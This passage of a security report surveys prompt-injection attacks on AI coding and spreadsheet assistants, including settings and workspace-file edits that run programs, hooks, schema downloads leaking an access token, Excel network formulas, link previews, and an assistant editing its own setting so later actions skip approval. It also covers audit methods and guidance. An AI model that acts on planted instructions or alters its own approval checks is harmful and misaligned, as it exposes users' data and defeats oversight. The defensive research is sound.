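VS Code also lets a programmer open several folders together as one workspace. A separate project file lists the workspace's folders and can hold the same settings as the ordinary settings file. Marzouk's third case used this workspace file.

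Cursor had already fixed the second case. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61590*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the workspace file as a way around that fix. An attacker who could influence the chat, for example through a compromised tool server, could run code by having the assistant change the workspace file. VS Code creates an untitled workspace file automatically, so a user could have one without choosing to create it. Cursor closed this route in version 1.7.

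The first fix protected one file, but any other file that can supply the dangerous setting needs the same protection. A developer who learns of these files one report at a time leaves each one unprotected until it is reported. Checking the setting itself, wherever it comes from, would be more reliable. VS Code already marks the settings that it ignores in untrusted projects, so much of the necessary list exists. An editor could require approval whenever an assistant's edit would change one of those settings.

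### How the makers responded

The responses that Marzouk records for the three cases differ by product:

| Feature used | Fixed with a CVE | Fixed without a CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Data file with a remote schema | Cursor, Roo Code, JetBrains Junie | GitHub Copilot, Kiro |
| Setting that names a program | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed | None listed |
| Same settings in a workspace file | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code | None listed |

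GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Roo Code appear in both of the last two rows, so all three products needed a second fix for the same underlying power.

Anthropic responded with a security warning in Claude Code's documentation. Claude Code can work alongside other companies' editors, so Anthropic can't change how those editors fetch schemas, and who should fix a shared feature is disputed. Because makers responded differently, anyone who checks products for the schema problem by searching the CVE catalogue would find Cursor, Roo Code and Junie but miss Copilot, Kiro and Claude Code.

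Cursor fixed the schema problem by turning off schema downloads by default. In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complains that this removed suggestions and error checking even from basic files found in most web projects, and calls coding without them "truly horrible". VS Code has since added an allowlist of sites it may fetch schemas from, which would let users permit only a well-known schema library. Cursor had not adopted the allowlist at the time of the thread, and its staff could not say when it would.

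A Cursor staff member suggested turning downloads back on only in trusted projects. The user objected that an assistant working in a trusted project could still read private files elsewhere on the computer, and the staff member agreed that the workaround "is not a full security control". The workaround also makes it more important to protect settings files, since a project's own settings can now override the safer default.

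### Edits that take effect before review

Many assistants show their edits with buttons to keep or undo each one. In VS Code, the edit has already happened when these buttons appear, although they look like an approval prompt.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a 2025 test by a company researcher. Text planted in an issue (a report or request posted about a project) led Copilot to change the command that starts one of its tool servers. VS Code reloaded the configuration and ran the new command, a harmless one that opened a calculator, before the researcher could review the change. Clicking "keep" would have had no effect, because the change was already saved to disk.

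GitHub says it designed the tool to save immediately because an agent often changes several files step by step. This makes sense for source code, where an assistant may need to change a function in one file and its test in another, then run the test, which it couldn't do if each edit had to wait for the user. Source code also usually has no effect until somebody runs it, whereas a settings file can take effect as soon as the editor rereads it.

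Johann Rehberger and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had reported the same underlying problem. In Rehberger's report, the assistant changed a project setting so that its later actions no longer needed approval. This was one of the assistant's own settings, unlike the linter setting in Marzouk's second case, but the same editing tool could change both.

Microsoft responded by making Copilot's agent mode ask for approval before changing certain files, which GitHub (2025) announced on 12 September. According to VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the default list covers common system folders, files outside the project, and "dotfiles", whose names begin with a dot and which often hold configuration. The release notes cite both accidental and malicious changes as reasons.

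How well this works depends on what the list contains. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the documentation for the data company's coding assistant, shows a default list that covers both kinds of settings file from Marzouk's cases, version-control files, and several files that control how a project is built. Users can add their own patterns. The last matching pattern takes precedence, so a broad rule added to save time could remove protection from a file listed earlier.

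VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that the approval rules apply to supported editing tools and don't cover every change an assistant makes through a terminal command or another tool. The list of edits awaiting review may also omit these changes. Users won't see the approval prompt if they have told VS Code to allow all actions or have saved an approval for that specific file. An auditor who tests only the editing tool could record a settings file as protected when the assistant can still change it another way.

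Microsoft has since relied on this protection to relax another one. In January 2026, VS Code's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* (2026) announced that if users had switched on automatic approval of terminal commands, assistants could run a project's npm scripts without asking each time. These scripts are commands that JavaScript projects define for tasks such as testing. Microsoft reasoned that the user must already have trusted the project and that the assistant needs approval to edit the file that defines the scripts. The change spares programmers a prompt for something they do all day, but the safety of running the scripts now depends on those two controls, so a gap in either matters more than before. Users can turn the new rule off.

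### Workspace Trust

VS Code introduced Workspace Trust in 2021 to stop unfamiliar projects from running code as soon as someone opened them. It asked users whether they trusted the project's authors. VS Code's post *Workspace Trust* (2021) explained that the feature asked because "VS Code can't tell if the code is malicious or not". The user might at least know whether the project came from an employer, a friend or a random person on the internet.

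If the user declines, VS Code runs in Restricted Mode. The user can still read and edit the files, but VS Code blocks the terminal, automated tasks, debugging and now AI agents. It also ignores the settings that could run a program, and disables or limits many extensions.

For years, VS Code asked users whether they trusted a folder when they first opened it, before they had seen its contents. The June 2026 releases changed this so that people could "browse new folders safely first" (GitHub, 2026). New folders now open in Restricted Mode with a banner, and the user can grant trust later. Users who ignore the banner stay protected, whereas a user in a hurry could easily dismiss the old question by clicking "yes".

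Other editors have similar modes with different rules for the assistant. According to Zed's *Worktree Trust*, Zed doesn't apply an untrusted folder's settings, tasks or debugging configuration. Theia IDE still shows its AI menus but disables their functions. IBM's *Workspace trust* says that its coding assistant, Bob, keeps working but ignores the project's settings and asks before using any tool, even if the user has switched on automatic approval. Bob's approach suits someone who wants help understanding an unfamiliar project they have just downloaded. In VS Code, that person has to trust the project before the assistant can explain it.

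Workspace Trust does little about Marzouk's second and third cases once the user has granted trust. Granting trust allows the assistant to run and also makes VS Code apply the settings that can start programs. After that, only the rules on editing files restrict the assistant's ability to change those settings.

The question is also about the project's authors, but planted instructions can come from someone else. Microsoft suggests that projects from well-known organisations are usually safe to trust. That may be true of their code, but strangers can post issues on a public project, and an assistant may read those issues or a web page long after the user has decided to trust the project. Excel had a similar flaw when it treated a workbook as safe because the user had created it.

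Users can also trust more than they remember, because trusting a folder covers every folder inside it. Someone who trusts the folder where they keep all their projects has also trusted whatever they download there later. Microsoft recommends keeping unfamiliar projects under a separate parent folder.

Once the user trusts a project in VS Code, its tool servers can start without a further prompt, according to the editor's security guide. By contrast, Amazon's assistant, Amazon Q Developer, requires explicit approval before any tool server starts and limits the information that servers receive from the user's system, according to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*. Amazon adopted the approval rule in 2026, after researchers found that a configuration file in a downloaded project could expose the user's cloud credentials. The rule adds a prompt, but users can judge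 one identifiable program more easily than a whole project.

Projects can define tasks that run automatically when someone opens the folder. VS Code used to allow this in trusted projects, but Microsoft turned automatic tasks off by default in the *January 2026 (version 1.109)* release (2026). Programmers who rely on them can turn them back on in their personal settings.

### More files that can run commands

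Disclosures in 2026 showed that the settings of programs used alongside the editor were also a risk. Most programmers use Git, a separate program that records each version of a project. Git has its own settings and can run commands called hooks at certain moments, such as when the user saves a new version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), published in February, reports that a manipulated assistant in Cursor could write a command into these settings. Git would later run the command outside the sandbox meant to contain the assistant, without any action by the user. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5.

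In June, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) described a similar problem in Cursor, involving a file from a competing product, Claude Code. Claude Code also has hooks, which run commands at set points in the assistant's work. Cursor read these hooks from the project and could run them when its assistant finished a turn, without dedicated approval. The hooks could come from a malicious project or from a file the assistant itself had created. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

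Some editors read configuration files made for another product, which is convenient for teams whose members use different assistants. VS Code also began doing this early in 2026, and its release notes promote the feature as a way to avoid keeping duplicate configurations. For an auditor, this means that files the editor's maker didn't design can affect the editor, and that an update can increase the number of files that do so without any change to the project.

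In March, AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) disclosed a more basic fault in Kiro. Opening a malicious project could run code because Kiro didn't properly enforce its trust boundary. AWS doesn't mention any action by the assistant, so this looks like the older danger that Workspace Trust was meant to prevent. Kiro 0.8.0 fixed the fault.

The schema problem also returned in GitHub Codespaces, which runs VS Code on a cloud computer. Orca Security, a cloud security vendor, named its attack RoguePilot. When a programmer opened a codespace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's text, so hidden instructions in the issue reached the model before the programmer typed anything. Copilot then read an access token through a link that led outside the project folder and put the token in a schema's address. Whoever received the token could change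 the project's code and so take over the project.

Orca's researcher had worked with Marzouk on the Cursor flaw and knew that Cursor had responded by turning schema downloads off. They were on by default in Codespaces. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Issues Abused in Copilot Attack Leading to Repository Takeover* reports that GitHub patched the vulnerability but doesn't say whether GitHub changed that default. Orca recommends disabling or tightly restricting automatic schema downloads, and not following links that lead out of the project.

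### Isolation

In a later interview, Resilient Cyber's *Exploiting AI IDEs*, Marzouk called isolation the most important defence, ahead of secure defaults that users can't easily override. A programmer can isolate the editor's tools from the rest of the computer by running them in a container or virtual machine. If a changed setting then starts a malicious program, that program can reach only what is inside.

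VS Code's own sandbox is narrower. It restricts the terminal commands that an assistant runs but doesn't cover every tool. The editor itself requests schema downloads, so the sandbox presumably wouldn't stop them. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the sandbox as a preview feature on Mac and Linux and experimental on Windows. The sandbox's network rules also need checking. Terminal sandboxing blocked all network access by default when Microsoft introduced it in February 2026, but according to the current security guide, the sandbox for Copilot sessions allows outbound connections unless someone restricts them.

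Even full isolation protects only what the user keeps out of the isolated environment. GitHub recommends Codespaces as a safer place to run an assistant, and the RoguePilot attack could not reach the programmer's own computer. But the codespace contained the access token, because a programmer needs one to save work back to the project. VS Code also trusts codespaces automatically.

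## Listing what the assistant inherits

Isolating an assistant or restricting its host requires knowing which host features the assistant can trigger. In most of the cases so far, researchers found these inherited capabilities one at a time by attacking a product. An auditor can instead list them in advance by taking each declared tool, working out which host features it can trigger, and recording what each feature can reach.

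No published method covers all of this. Attack surface measurement and threat modelling predate AI assistants, so using them here means reasoning by analogy from servers and operating systems. Marzouk's threat model, Anthropic's list of spreadsheet functions and recent guidance from security bodies deal with AI, but most of the guidance concerns tools that somebody deliberately gave the assistant.

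### Counting attack opportunities

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed judging a system's security by counting its "attack opportunities", the features of the running system that attackers are most likely to use. People have often counted a program's bugs or its entries in public vulnerability catalogues instead, but a bug count misses undiscovered bugs, and a catalogue doesn't show how a particular machine is set up. Counting features also works when every feature behaves correctly, so it suits a function like IMAGE, which has no bug to count.

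Together, these opportunities make up the system's **attack surface**. Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, had listed 17 kinds for Windows, including open network connections and guest accounts. Pincus and Wing noticed that the list left out "enablers", features that an attacker uses on the way to a target. They added three, all of which let Internet Explorer and the mail program Outlook Express run code from a web page or message. Enablers are the kind of feature that matters most for an embedded assistant.

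Each kind of feature on the list has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3, which fell to 395.4 after the researchers followed a security checklist and switched off unneeded features. Windows 2000 came with the web server enabled. Howard and colleagues report that many Windows 2000 users hit by the Code Red and Nimda worms, including one of the three researchers, did not know they were running a web server.

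They also warn against relying on the total. A system with ten open connections and no weak accounts could get the same score as one with ten weak accounts and no open connections. For an inventory, it is therefore more useful to record that an assistant can trigger four functions that contact outside servers than to give the assistant a score of 60.

The paper defines a vulnerability as a difference between what a system does and what its makers intended. By that definition, IMAGE is not a vulnerability in Excel alone, because Microsoft intended it to load pictures from the web. But it is one in Excel with an assistant inside it, because nobody intended a stranger's text to determine the picture's address. This may help explain why some makers assigned CVE numbers to Marzouk's schema problem and others did not.

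### Entry points, exit points and effort

In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) turned this idea into a more systematic procedure. They consider only attacks in which someone sends data into a system or gets data out of it, so they begin by identifying everything that allows either.

An **entry point** is code that receives data from outside the program, and an **exit point** is code that sends data out. A **channel** is a connection through which an attacker can reach the system, such as a network socket. An **untrusted data item** is stored data that both the system and an attacker can use, such as a configuration file. An attacker who can write to that file can influence the program later without connecting to it.

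Entry and exit points can be indirect. If one piece of code passes data to another, which then sends it out, the first is an indirect exit point. This is close to a formal definition of an inherited capability. For example, "write to a cell" passes a formula to Excel, and Excel sends the request to the internet.

Indirect points are the hardest to find. Manadhata and colleagues measured two mail servers and two file-transfer servers, and found no analysis tool that could trace data from one piece of code to another. They identified some indirect entry points in the mail servers but no indirect exit points, and they describe their results as underestimates. Data is even harder to trace in an embedded assistant, because it passes through a language model and then into a host that another company may have written.

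Simply counting the points would treat them all as equally dangerous, so the method weights each one by dividing its **damage potential** by the **effort** needed to use it. Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do with the resource. For code, it depends on the privileges with which the code runs. For a channel, it depends on the communication protocol, and for stored data, on the type of data, since a file can contain a program but some other kinds of record can't. Effort is the work needed to obtain the necessary access rights. The measurement is a set of three sums:

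( Σ der₁(m), Σ der₂(c), Σ der₃(d) )

In this formula, m is an entry or exit point in the set M, c is a channel in the set C, and d is an untrusted data item in the set I. Σ means the sum over every member of the set. The functions der₁, der₂ and der₃ give the ratio of damage potential to effort for code, channels and data respectively.

The ratio shows how an assistant can make an old feature more dangerous without changing it. Suppose an analyst gives IMAGE a damage potential of 4. If an attacker can insert the formula only with permission to edit the workbook, the analyst might also set the effort at 4, for a ratio of 1. If an assistant will insert it after reading a stranger's table, the effort might drop to 1, raising the ratio to 4. These numbers are invented, and real ones would depend on the analyst's judgement, but the ratio would clearly rise.

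A large attack surface means that attackers could exploit any bugs in a program more easily or do more damage with them, not that the program has many bugs. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems*, a more recent paper, combines the same ratio with data from public catalogues of vulnerabilities and weaknesses to produce a score between 0 and 1. This score might underrate inherited capabilities, because a feature that works as designed often has no entry in those catalogues.

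### Drawing where the data goes

**Threat modelling** means examining a design for ways someone could misuse it, preferably before release. Analysts often start with a **data-flow diagram**, which shows the people and outside systems involved, the running programs, the places that store data, and arrows for the data that moves between them. They then draw **trust boundaries** wherever data passes between parties that don't trust each other equally. For each arrow that crosses a boundary, they ask what would happen if someone read, falsified or redirected the data.

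A developer who diagrams Claude for Excel based only on its tools might include the user, the add-in, the model and the workbook. The model reads and writes to the workbook, and no arrow leads to the open web. The diagram looks safe because it shows the workbook only as data storage.

But Excel also acts on what the workbook contains, so an accurate diagram would show Excel as a separate running program, with one arrow from the workbook to Excel and another from Excel to an outside server. It would also show the stranger's table entering the workbook. The analyst could then trace the path that the CellShock attack took from the stranger's text, through the model and a cell, to the stranger's server.

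For every place an assistant can write to, the analyst needs to find out which programs read it next, because a file that seems only to store data can trigger an action. A code editor may reread its settings file and start a program. In the ReLeak attack, Microsoft's servers processed a document in OneDrive and followed a link inside it.

### Marzouk's revised threat model

Marzouk told The Hacker News that the most surprising result of the IDEsaster study was that several attack chains worked on every AI editor tested. The editors' makers had considered the model and the tools they gave it. Marzouk added a stage for the features of the base software.

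In this threat model, planted text first misleads the model. The model then uses a tool, perhaps one as ordinary as a file-editing tool. The edit triggers an editor feature that sends data out or runs a program. A reviewer who examines only the tool sees an assistant editing a file, and may reasonably approve it.

The extra stage also makes the work easier to share, because the makers of editors built on VS Code could all start from the same inventory of its features. Each maker would still have to check its own additions and default settings.

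Under a broader principle that Marzouk calls "Secure for AI", makers should design their products, and review existing features, on the assumption that an AI agent will operate them. According to Resilient Cyber, Marzouk argues that nobody built older editors with autonomous agents in mind, and expects the same gap in cloud environments, collaboration tools and the automated systems that build and release software. Marzouk worked for Microsoft, which makes VS Code, at the time of that interview, so the criticism also applied to the researcher's own employer.

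Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted by ReversingLabs, links the idea to Secure by Design, a principle promoted by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that makes security part of a product's design from the start. He wants vendors to reassess every feature of the base editor by asking "what an autonomous agent could do with it".

Reviewing every feature of a program as large as VS Code or Excel would take a long time, and most features, such as those that change a font, need little review. A reviewer could begin with features that contact a server, start a program, read files elsewhere or change permissions. This would have caught all three of Marzouk's case studies, but the reviewer has to know which features do these things.

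### A worked example

Anthropic has published part of such a list for spreadsheets. Its help page for Claude for Excel lists 23 functions, plus a family whose names begin with CUBE, in connection with a confirmation pop-up. The page groups them into seven categories: external data fetching, external imports, dynamic references, command execution, code execution, file system access and system information. Some of the functions belong to Google Sheets, though the page describes an Excel add-in.

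The page gives only names and categories. An inventory also needs to record what triggers each feature, what it can access, whose permissions it uses and which approvals apply. The table gives these details for six entries, with Anthropic's category in brackets.

| Feature | What sets it off | What it reaches | Whose permissions it uses | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGE (file system access) | Excel loads the picture when the formula enters a cell | Web servers with https addresses | The user's access to the workbook | Claude's pop-up; Excel's linked data setting, which gave no warning in PromptArmor's test |
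| WEBSERVICE (external data fetching) | Excel calculates the formula | Web services on the internet or the organisation's own network | The user's access to the workbook and position on the network | Claude's pop-up; Excel's notice when someone opens a workbook containing the function |
| CUBE functions (external data fetching) | Excel calculates the formula | A database connected to the workbook | The account that the connection uses | Claude's pop-up; Excel's data connection settings |
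| IMPORTDATA (external imports) | Sheets calculates the formula, then checks for updates hourly while the document is open | Any web address, unless an administrator has set an allowlist | The access that an editor has allowed for the whole spreadsheet | Google's banner, once per spreadsheet |
| INDIRECT (dynamic references) | Excel calculates the formula | Cells that the formula identifies through text | The user's access to open workbooks | Claude's pop-up |
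| DDE (command execution) | Excel contacts another program | Programs on the user's computer | The user's account on the computer | Claude's pop-up; Excel doesn't start other programs this way by default |

The permissions column shows differences that aren't clear from the function names. An outsider usually can't reach a service on a company's internal network, but Excel on an employee's computer may be able to. A CUBE function may query a database that the outsider couldn't open. In both cases, Excel could become a confused deputy even if the assistant has no network or database tools.

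The approval column mixes protections from different companies. Claude's pop-up applies only to Claude, so an organisation that switches to another assistant loses it. Excel's settings apply no matter who or what wrote the formula. An inventory should therefore describe a particular assistant in a particular host. Users can also let Claude act without checking each step, so the auditor has to record users' approval settings too.

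Anthropic writes that users can approve "all of Claude's actions" through a pop-up that appears when each tool is triggered, and then lists the functions. The list could be complete or could give examples of sensitive actions, which leaves some doubt about how the pop-up works. It also covers only functions, while on the same page Anthropic says that Claude can edit pivot tables and charts, set data validation rules and prepare workbooks for printing. A full inventory would need entries for these features, even if most of them are harmless.

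### Where the categories are debatable

IMAGE is the most important entry whose category is questionable. Anthropic puts it under file system access, next to functions that list and write files. But the version PromptArmor used loads a picture from the web, so it belongs at least as much with WEBSERVICE under external data fetching. An administrator who looked for functions that contact the network only in the two "external" categories would miss the function used in the best-known attack on the product.

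The "external" categories also contain functions with very different risks. FILTERXML extracts values from text it is given, so it doesn't contact the network. TRANSLATE sends text to Microsoft's translation service. This may matter to a company with strict privacy rules, but an attacker can't choose the destination as they can with WEBSERVICE. An inventory could record separately whether data leaves the host and who chooses where it goes.

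In Manadhata and colleagues' terms, a function that imports data from a web address is both an entry point and an exit point. Words such as "fetching" and "import" describe only what the user receives, and a reviewer who reads "external imports" as a purely inward flow would miss the risk of data leaving through the same function.

Two entries under system information, RTD and REGISTER.ID, could also fit other categories. RTD brings live data from another program into the workbook, so it resembles an external data source. REGISTER.ID can register a library of outside code, so it is closer to code execution.

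Several functions on the list, including FORMULA and FWRITE, come from a macro language Excel had before VBA, although Anthropic says Claude has no macro capabilities. Anthropic may have listed them as a sensible precaution, but a reader can't tell whether Claude could use them without the pop-up.

PromptArmor's guide to spreadsheets groups an assistant's dangerous actions by their consequences. It covers formulas that contact the network, changes to cells across a workbook, and scripts. This grouping is less detailed than Anthropic's list but a better basis for deciding what to block. The guide also mentions HYPERLINK and custom functions, which are not on Anthropic's list. HYPERLINK sends data only if the user clicks, which may be why Anthropic left it out. Custom functions are a harder problem because each organisation can write its own, so no published list could name them all.

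### What OWASP's guidance covers

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software risks, calls the general problem **excessive agency**. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from its model. The definition applies whatever caused the output, so it covers mistakes as well as attacks.

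To prevent it, OWASP recommends giving the model as few extensions (declared tools) as possible. A system that doesn't need to fetch web pages, for example, shouldn't have an extension that does. The maker of a spreadsheet assistant could follow this advice exactly and still leave the assistant able to contact the web through IMAGE.

OWASP also recommends limiting what each extension can do. That advice can cover inherited capabilities, but only if developers recognise that a tool that writes to cells can run the host's formulas.

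Excessive agency has since risen from sixth place to third in the list of risks for applications built on language models that OWASP (2026) published in August. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* treats the rise as a sign that losses are now concentrated in autonomous systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports more cautiously that practitioners believed the threat had grown. The ranking is a good reason to check for excessive agency, but it doesn't measure how often inherited capabilities cause losses.

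OWASP has a separate top ten for AI agents. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, reproduces its headings. They include "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", "Identity and Privilege Abuse" and "Unexpected Code Execution", but none specifically covers features of the host. An image formula that leaks figures fits best under tool misuse, while an editor setting that starts a program fits under unexpected code execution. A team that files its findings under these headings could therefore record two results of the same oversight as unrelated problems.

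Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates tool misuse with an invoice agent that someone tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. Email is a declared tool, so a reviewer can find it in the agent's configuration. If the agent only writes invoice totals to a spreadsheet, the reviewer has to know how the spreadsheet works to find the equivalent danger.

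The agentic list also promotes "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting only the autonomy an agent needs for safe, limited tasks. Least privilege limits what a program may access, and least agency also limits what it may decide for itself. An assistant that needs permission to write an import formula might still have to let the user choose the address.

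### Official guidance on inventories

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) recommends that organisations keep a trusted registry of AI agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any that are not listed. It also recommends a registry of third-party components and an allowlist of approved tools and their versions.

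An organisation that followed this advice would know which assistants it had and which tools they could use, but not necessarily what those tools could set off in Excel or Teams. The agencies come closer to covering this in an appendix, where they advise owners to include only components they fully understand, including the "processes that it may trigger". Applying this to both the assistant and its host would require an inventory of inherited capabilities, but the appendix doesn't explain how to make one.

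The NIST documents that the agencies cite are broader still, covering general AI risk management, secure software development and "zero trust", in which a system checks each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. An organisation could use them to decide who should approve an inventory or how to enforce its restrictions, but it would still need a list of the features the assistant inherits.

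The agencies warn that examining each component separately isn't enough, because risks often come from how components interact. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method. An analyst starts with the losses to prevent, diagrams how each part of the system controls the others, and looks for situations in which taking or not taking an action could lead to a loss.

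In an STPA analysis of Copilot Cowork, the loss could be an outsider obtaining a private file. Cowork's approval prompt is one control against that loss. The analyst would ask when failing to show the prompt could be dangerous, and one case to examine would be messages that users send to themselves. The analyst would then have to consider what Teams does when it displays such a message. STPA doesn't guarantee that someone will notice the outside images, but it directs attention to how the two programs interact, which a separate review of each could miss.

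### Why a list misses things

Howard and colleagues admitted that even their expanded list for Windows had gaps. For example, it omitted programs that can start automatically because of a file's type. They did this work at Microsoft, where Wing was a visitor and the others were employees. A customer who relies on public help pages has less information, and may never learn about a background service that processes saved files.

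New releases make a complete list outdated. Someone who listed Excel's network functions in July 2022 would have included WEBSERVICE but not IMAGE, which Microsoft announced the following month. The assistant changes too. OpenAI removed the ChatGPT add-on's ability to generate scripts, but the permissions on its public listing stayed the same. The agencies warn that incomplete or outdated allowlists can give agents access to resources and commands beyond their intended privileges.

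Two copies of the same host can differ in their add-ins. One finance department may have an add-in that supplies live market data through its own functions, while another has none. An inventory from the assistant's maker can't cover both departments accurately, so each organisation has to add entries for its own add-ins.

Combinations of features are the hardest to list because the features involved can look harmless, as they did in Copilot Cowork. An inventory with 40 entries has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and nobody is likely to examine them all by hand. Data-flow diagrams help because an analyst can start with the private data and follow only the paths that lead outside, or start with untrusted text and follow what it can influence.

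Dating each entry and noting the host and assistant versions makes an outdated inventory easier to recognise. Developers can also reduce the damage from omissions by listing the functions the assistant may use and blocking everything else, rather than listing the functions that need a warning. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle "fail-safe defaults". A new network function would then stay blocked until somebody reviewed it. However, users would also have to wait for useful new functions, and the assistant couldn't write their custom ones.

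### Remove, restrict, ask or accept

Someone then has to decide what to do about each listed entry. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. Reversibility matters particularly for outbound requests, which nobody can undo.

Removing the capability gives the strongest protection and makes sense if few users need it from the assistant. For example, most people who ask for a budget don't need the assistant to be able to start other programs through DDE.

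Restriction suits features that users need for a limited purpose. Examples are Google's allowlist for import functions and Slack's option to turn off previews in an app's messages.

Asking the user for approval makes sense when an action is sometimes necessary and its effect is clear enough to judge. The agencies recommend human checkpoints where mistakes would be serious, and give outbound network traffic as an example. They also advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. PromptArmor suspected that a language model controlled when Claude's network warning appeared. If so, the add-in did not follow that advice.

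Approval prompts become less useful when there are too many of them. Marzouk told Resilient Cyber that developers who face hundreds of actions from an agent grow tired of approving them and start to let it act without asking. Anthropic's list may have a similar problem because INDIRECT triggers the same pop-up as WEBSERVICE. Financial models often use INDIRECT for ordinary calculations, so a user who has approved it 20 times may approve a web request out of habit.

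It may be safer to accept INDIRECT when it appears alone, since it doesn't send data anywhere, and to ask only when the same formula can also contact a server. But data could pass through several cells before it reaches the function that sends it, so checking one formula at a time might miss the connection. Whoever accepts an entry should record the reason, so that a later reviewer can tell whether a new feature has made it invalid.

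## Testing which features work for the assistant

An entry in the inventory is only a prediction until somebody tests it, because the documents behind it may be wrong. Microsoft's documentation stated that no network traffic could leave Copilot's code interpreter, but Cato's researchers got data out. A setting can also fail to block what it is supposed to block. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, an AI agent from the software company Atlassian, that got around an organisation-level control on web searches. Work tickets and internal documents ended up in the researchers' server log. An administrator who had switched that control on would probably have marked the route as closed.

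Approval prompts need testing too. Copilot Cowork messaged its own user without asking for approval, and in PromptArmor's retest of Claude for Excel, the new warning about network formulas did not always appear.

A feature may also behave differently when software triggers it instead of a person. Slack lets an app turn off previews for its own messages, so a tester who pastes a link by hand learns how Slack treats people's links but not the assistant's. Google's banner appears when somebody first adds an import formula to a sheet, and only a test can show whether it also appears when an add-on does so. The test therefore has to go through the assistant, with the account, settings and kind of document that staff use. It is still useful to repeat the action by hand for comparison. If a formula typed by a person contacts the test server and the assistant's formula doesn't, something is blocking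 the assistant, and the auditor should find out what it is before relying on it.

Most of this testing requires no planted instructions. A tester can openly ask the assistant for a picture from a server that the organisation controls, with made-up data in the picture's address, and then check the server's log. If the request arrives, the route is open, even if the model is hard to fool. If the assistant refuses, the tester learns something about the model but still doesn't know whether the route is open. The tester also has to keep monitoring the log after the chat ends to catch delayed requests, like those from Sheets imports and Copilot's saved files.

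### PromptArmor's public test of link previews

In February 2026, PromptArmor opened a public test page for link previews that worked in much the same way. Visitors had an agent post a link to the page in whatever messaging app they used. If the app fetched the link to build a preview, the page logged the request and showed the visitor the data sent with it.

PromptArmor could tell from the log which preview program had fetched a link, such as Slack's or Telegram's, and could count which apps fetched the most, but it couldn't tell which agent had written the link. It therefore asked visitors to "claim" their log entries and name the agent responsible, and let them report agents whose links had produced no preview. The test has since closed.

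PromptArmor published the results as charts, and other writers reported some of the pairings of agent and app. OpenClaw in Telegram fetched links with its default settings. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building custom agents) and Slack with certain bots. Intelligibberish's blog summary, *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click*, says that Claude's Slack integration did not trigger the problem and that the messaging app Signal appears more resistant, but it doesn't name the agents that people tried in Signal.

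Slack appears on both sides, which makes sense if some developers had turned previews off for their apps' messages and others hadn't. An administrator therefore can't look up one answer for Slack, because each result applies only to a specific agent in a specific app with certain settings.

The test can't show how common the problem is. Its participants volunteered, and presumably they read security research and were curious about new agents. A popular pairing would also collect many reports even if it were no riskier than an obscure one. Nobody can turn the counts into rates without knowing how many people tried each pairing.

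A report backed by a logged request also deserves more trust than a report of no preview. The logged request proves that some app fetched the link, although the visitor might have named the wrong agent or pasted the link by hand. A report of no preview could mean that the pairing is safe, or that an administrator had already disabled previews, or that the agent had declined to write the link, so an auditor and I would both be wrong to treat it as proof of safety.

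### Automatic testing of agents' own code

Testing every feature by hand is slow, and academic researchers have built programs that look for flaws in AI applications automatically. Most of them start with a list of **sinks**, functions that can do harm if an attacker controls their input, such as a function that runs text as code. The programs then look for a path from something an attacker can influence to a sink.

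*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, a tool for finding remote code execution (RCE) vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine. LLMSmith analyzes the source code of frameworks, the ready-made components from which developers build AI apps, and traces which functions call which others. The researchers then try attack prompts on apps built with the vulnerable frameworks.

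Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, added **fuzzing**, running a program many times on varied inputs and watching for failures. Their system, AgentFuzz, writes a prompt meant to reach a sink, observes how far the agent gets, and revises the prompt. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, extended the approach to flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in a row.

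| | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 11 frameworks and 51 apps | 20 open-source agents | 20 open-source agents with 998 tools |
| Confirmed findings | 20 flaws in the frameworks, 17 of them acknowledged by developers; 17 apps successfully attacked | 34 flaws in 14 agents | 365 flaws in 19 agents |
| False positives | 13.7% of the call chains it extracted | None among its 34 reports | 17 of 200 sampled tool chains contained an error; the 365 flaws count only reproduced attacks |
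| Covers host features? | No | No | No |

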